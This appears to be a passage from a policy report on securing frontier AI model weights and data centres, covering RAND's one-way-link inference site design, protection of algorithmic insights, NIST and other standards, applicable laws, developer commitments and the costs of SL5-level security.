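The SL5 Standard suits a developer's own research. Emergency services or a defence ministry would need something different, a well-protected site that answers questions from outside. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes one, also designed for SL5, which would run finished models but not train them. It combines three techniques:

- **Partitions** divide the system into compartments, so that an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the rest.
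- **Data diodes** are links that carry data in one direction only. A typical one is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so no signal can return.
- **Formally verified protocols** are rules for exchanging messages, with a mathematical proof that the design obeys them for every possible message. Testing can cover only a sample, since even a 20-byte message has more than 10^48 possible values.

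The following example shows how the techniques could work together. It illustrates the principle and is not RAND's blueprint.

1. **Entry.** After a dam breaks, an emergency planner asks which roads to close. A terminal turns the question into plain text of limited length and sends it through a diode. Because no confirmation can come back that way, the terminal sends several copies in case one arrives damaged.
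2. **Inspection.** A small partition checks that the message has the permitted format and discards it otherwise. It does nothing else, which makes it simple enough to verify.
3. **Answer.** The question crosses another diode to the partition that holds the weights. The model writes its answer there, with fixed software and no internet connection.
4. **Release.** The answer crosses a third diode to an exit partition, which checks its format and length and limits how much can leave each day.
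5. **Exit.** A last diode carries the answer to the planner's terminal.

An intruder who took over the exit partition could not send commands back to the model. An intruder who planted malicious code through a question could get data out only through the exit checks. But a diode lets out answers with stolen data hidden in them as well as ordinary ones, so the site still needs the outbound limits and answer checks already described. A proof also covers only the specific properties proved, and doesn't protect against a bribed technician or a chip altered in the factory.

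RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most uses. The model could not look up today's news or use a new tool without a controlled change to the site. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young had made similar choices five months earlier in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, then removed every step and feature the site could do without. Their site has no networking and few people in it, and its users must tolerate delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, which is roughly the SL5 Standard's approach, has "limited upside".

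| | SL5 Standard | RAND's inference site |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and internal use | Answering questions with a finished model |
| Starting point | An existing catalogue of controls | A new design with as few features as possible |
| Outside connections | None | Limited, through one-way links |
| Software | New code after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Readiness | Target of 2028 or 2029 | Possible with proven technology, after detailed design and prototypes |

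RAND's optimism about proven technology applies to a site that keeps attackers away from the hardware. Gekker and colleagues consider a different safeguard, tamper-resistant modules, which have to protect the weights even from someone who has the module in hand. They report that leading firms expect to need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that resists tampering by states. A site without such modules depends more heavily on its guards and staff.

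### Ideas that don't fit in an enclave

Enclaves and diodes protect a large file in a known place. In July 2026 RAND published a separate study of algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in these techniques halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who was two years behind and obtained all the missing insights would need only an eighth as much computing power for the same performance.

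The study lists 44 ways to obtain a developer's techniques and defines five levels for protecting them, in addition to the levels for weights. A developer does not need the same level for both. It might protect its weights against standard state operations but follow only good corporate practice for its techniques. But whoever steals the weights may also learn some of the techniques behind them.

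The experts RAND consulted thought recruiting or tricking people was highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee may also reveal a secret by accident in a conference talk. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each researcher knows only what their work requires. One team might know how the company selects its training data and another how it arranges the model's layers, so recruiting one person would not give a spy the whole method.

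Compartmentalisation prevents researchers from hearing about each other's work, which is often how they make progress. At the top two levels, a company might also have to restrict travel and remote work. RAND expects the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, because insights are part of nearly everything researchers do. It doesn't say which insights need these restrictions. Competitors may soon discover some of them independently, so a developer would do better to reserve the strictest rules for the few that would keep their value.

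### Gaps in ordinary standards

Developers that don't need SL5 still lack a finished standard for AI clusters, as Guo and Tomlinson state in NIST's draft SP 800-239 of July 2026. The draft follows the US government's request, in its AI Action Plan, for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to another project.

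Guo and Tomlinson point out that auditors traditionally check a system at one moment, whereas an AI data centre's models, data and software change constantly. They recommend automatically recording who has used which data and models, and requiring a person to approve critical actions, such as releasing a new model for use. If customers share a chip and the operator doesn't properly clear its memory between jobs, one customer may be able to read data left by the previous one.

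The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO 27001, with the needs of a site where one company trains its own models. It identifies six main gaps.

| Subject | Why ordinary standards fall short |
|---|---|
| Internal traffic | They concentrate on data entering and leaving, but most of a cluster's traffic passes between chips |
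| Management systems | An intruder in the management controllers' network could spread across the whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | A few suppliers dominate, so buyers have little power to demand changes |
| Checkpoints | Each is both a means of recovery and a portable copy of the model |
| Detection and response | Usual monitoring can't keep up, and stopping a run to investigate wastes costly chip time |
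| Physical attack and emissions | Few standards outside classified work require enough shielding |

A company can't secure the traffic inside an AI data centre just by buying a bigger firewall, because there is too much of it. If 100,000 chips each have a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, they can exchange up to 40 petabits (about 5,000 terabytes) a second. An operator can instead check each machine's identity, approve the software it runs and closely guard the links to the outside, which have much less capacity.

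Like the SL5 Task Force, the foundation recommends keeping the existing standards and adding overlays to them. It also recommends common names for events such as the theft of weights or the poisoning of a checkpoint. NIST is developing its own overlays for AI systems, in a project it has renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

Companies also have some influence over what NIST adopts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, advised them to comment on the draft so that the final version would leave them enough flexibility. Some flexibility is sensible because clusters differ, but if the standard allowed too much, customers could not use it to compare sites.

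### What the law requires

None of these documents binds a private company unless a law or contract adopts it. The rules that do bind companies are broader.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main security duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud companies and data centre operators that serve customers, with exceptions for many small firms | Manage risks; give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 |
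| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| UK NIS Regulations 2018 | Cloud companies, except the smallest | Appropriate security; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish and follow a plan that covers the protection of unreleased weights |
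| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | From 1 January 2027, safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access to weights |

The description of the Illinois law comes from Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. That law and the EU's AI Act come closest to imposing a direct duty to protect a model. Neither specifies a level on RAND's scale, so a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether SL3 is enough.

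NIS2 might not cover an AI developer's private training site, because its preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and runs only for its own purposes. It does cover a colocation operator that rents a hall to an AI developer. The directive works through national laws, and many EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline to pass them.

In the UK, a bill introduced in November 2025 proposed to bring data centres of at least one megawatt under the security rules, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Almost any large AI cluster would exceed both thresholds. The US has no general federal security standard that private AI data centres must meet, and NIST's draft is voluntary for them. California requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury.

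### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. They did not specify a level of security, so a company could keep the promise and still be vulnerable to an attack by a state.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended roughly SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The SL5 Task Force describes full automation of AI research as the main reason to have SL5, so the two differ by one level on the same kind of model.

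Security chiefs and engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 Standard, but the document says that its acknowledgements do not imply endorsement. Neither company appears to have promised publicly to reach SL5 by a particular date.

### Estimates of where developers stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two unnamed people familiar with the matter estimated that both companies were at or just below SL3. Neither company has published a score, but the estimate is consistent with Anthropic's own admission about state attackers and with the earlier estimate in the FAR.AI talk. A company even slightly below SL3 might keep out most professional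 hackers and still lose its weights to an employee.

In 2025 Gladstone AI, the consultancy that described the $20,000 attack, judged every new AI data centre in the United States vulnerable to Chinese espionage, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. This judgement is less informative than it seems, because RAND had already found that nobody could reach SL5. It also does not show how hard it would be to steal from any particular site.

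### Whether any site could hold out

Sceptics can cite the SL5 Standard itself, which says that private vetting may be inadequate and that long-distance links may be impossible to secure. It also requires developers to screen all incoming data for attempts to poison or manipulate a model, but says that the best available methods fail against skilled attackers. A state with a thousand experts and several years needs to find only one weakness that the defenders missed, and it can buy the same chips to practise on.

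Supporters reply that defenders don't have to be perfect, since even SL5 allows for some successful attacks. Several independent barriers also make an attack much harder. If a state had a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of six barriers, it would get past all six only once in 64 attempts, and each failure might alert the defenders. This argument assumes that the barriers are independent, but one corrupt custodian might help an attacker past several at once.

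Much of the disagreement depends on what the site has to do. A site with one finished model, fixed software and a handful of staff gives an attacker few openings. RAND argues fairly convincingly that such a site is possible, though nobody has yet tested this against a real adversary. A company where thousands of people change the software every day is far harder to defend. The evidence so far supports SL5 as a realistic goal only for the first kind of site. Even with such a site, spies could learn the techniques behind the model from the people who developed it elsewhere.

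### The price in money and speed

The SL5 Standard does not estimate what its measures would cost. Suppose, for illustration, that they added 10 per cent to the cost of the $35 billion New Carlisle site and slowed research there by 20 per cent.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 10 per cent of $35 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Slower research | 20 per cent of the site's value, spread over a five-year life | $7 billion |

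Under these assumptions, lost speed would cost twice as much as construction. A year's research would take 15 months, and a competitor without the restrictions could overtake the company. Developers therefore have a reason to delay the restrictions until their rivals accept them too.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. A developer could limit the risk by building the shielded halls now and adopting the strictest daily rules only once its models justified them. If the models never did, the developer would lose some of the construction money, but it would not have slowed its research in the meantime.

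### Who should pay

IAPS also argues that companies are likely to spend too little because they don't bear the full cost of a theft. Suppose a theft of model weights would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, and better security would cut the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The improvement would be worth $200 million to the developer and $1 billion to society as a whole. If it cost $500 million, the developer would have no financial reason to buy it, although its benefit to society would be twice its cost.

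A law could close that gap by making developers pay, or the government could contribute. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings.

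The case for public money is strongest for research that every developer could use, such as tamper-resistant hardware, because no single company would capture the whole benefit. It is weaker for the walls and guards of one company's data centre. AI developers are among the best-funded companies in the world, and they would keep the profits from models that taxpayers had helped to protect.

Some of what SL5 may need is not for sale. Only the government and its contractors can get the strongest NSA-certified encryption devices, and the government's trusted chip factory programme is similarly restricted. Government clearance investigators can also check records that no company can see. A developer could pay for its own buildings and get these things through a classified contract, but the government would then have a say in who may work on the developer's models.
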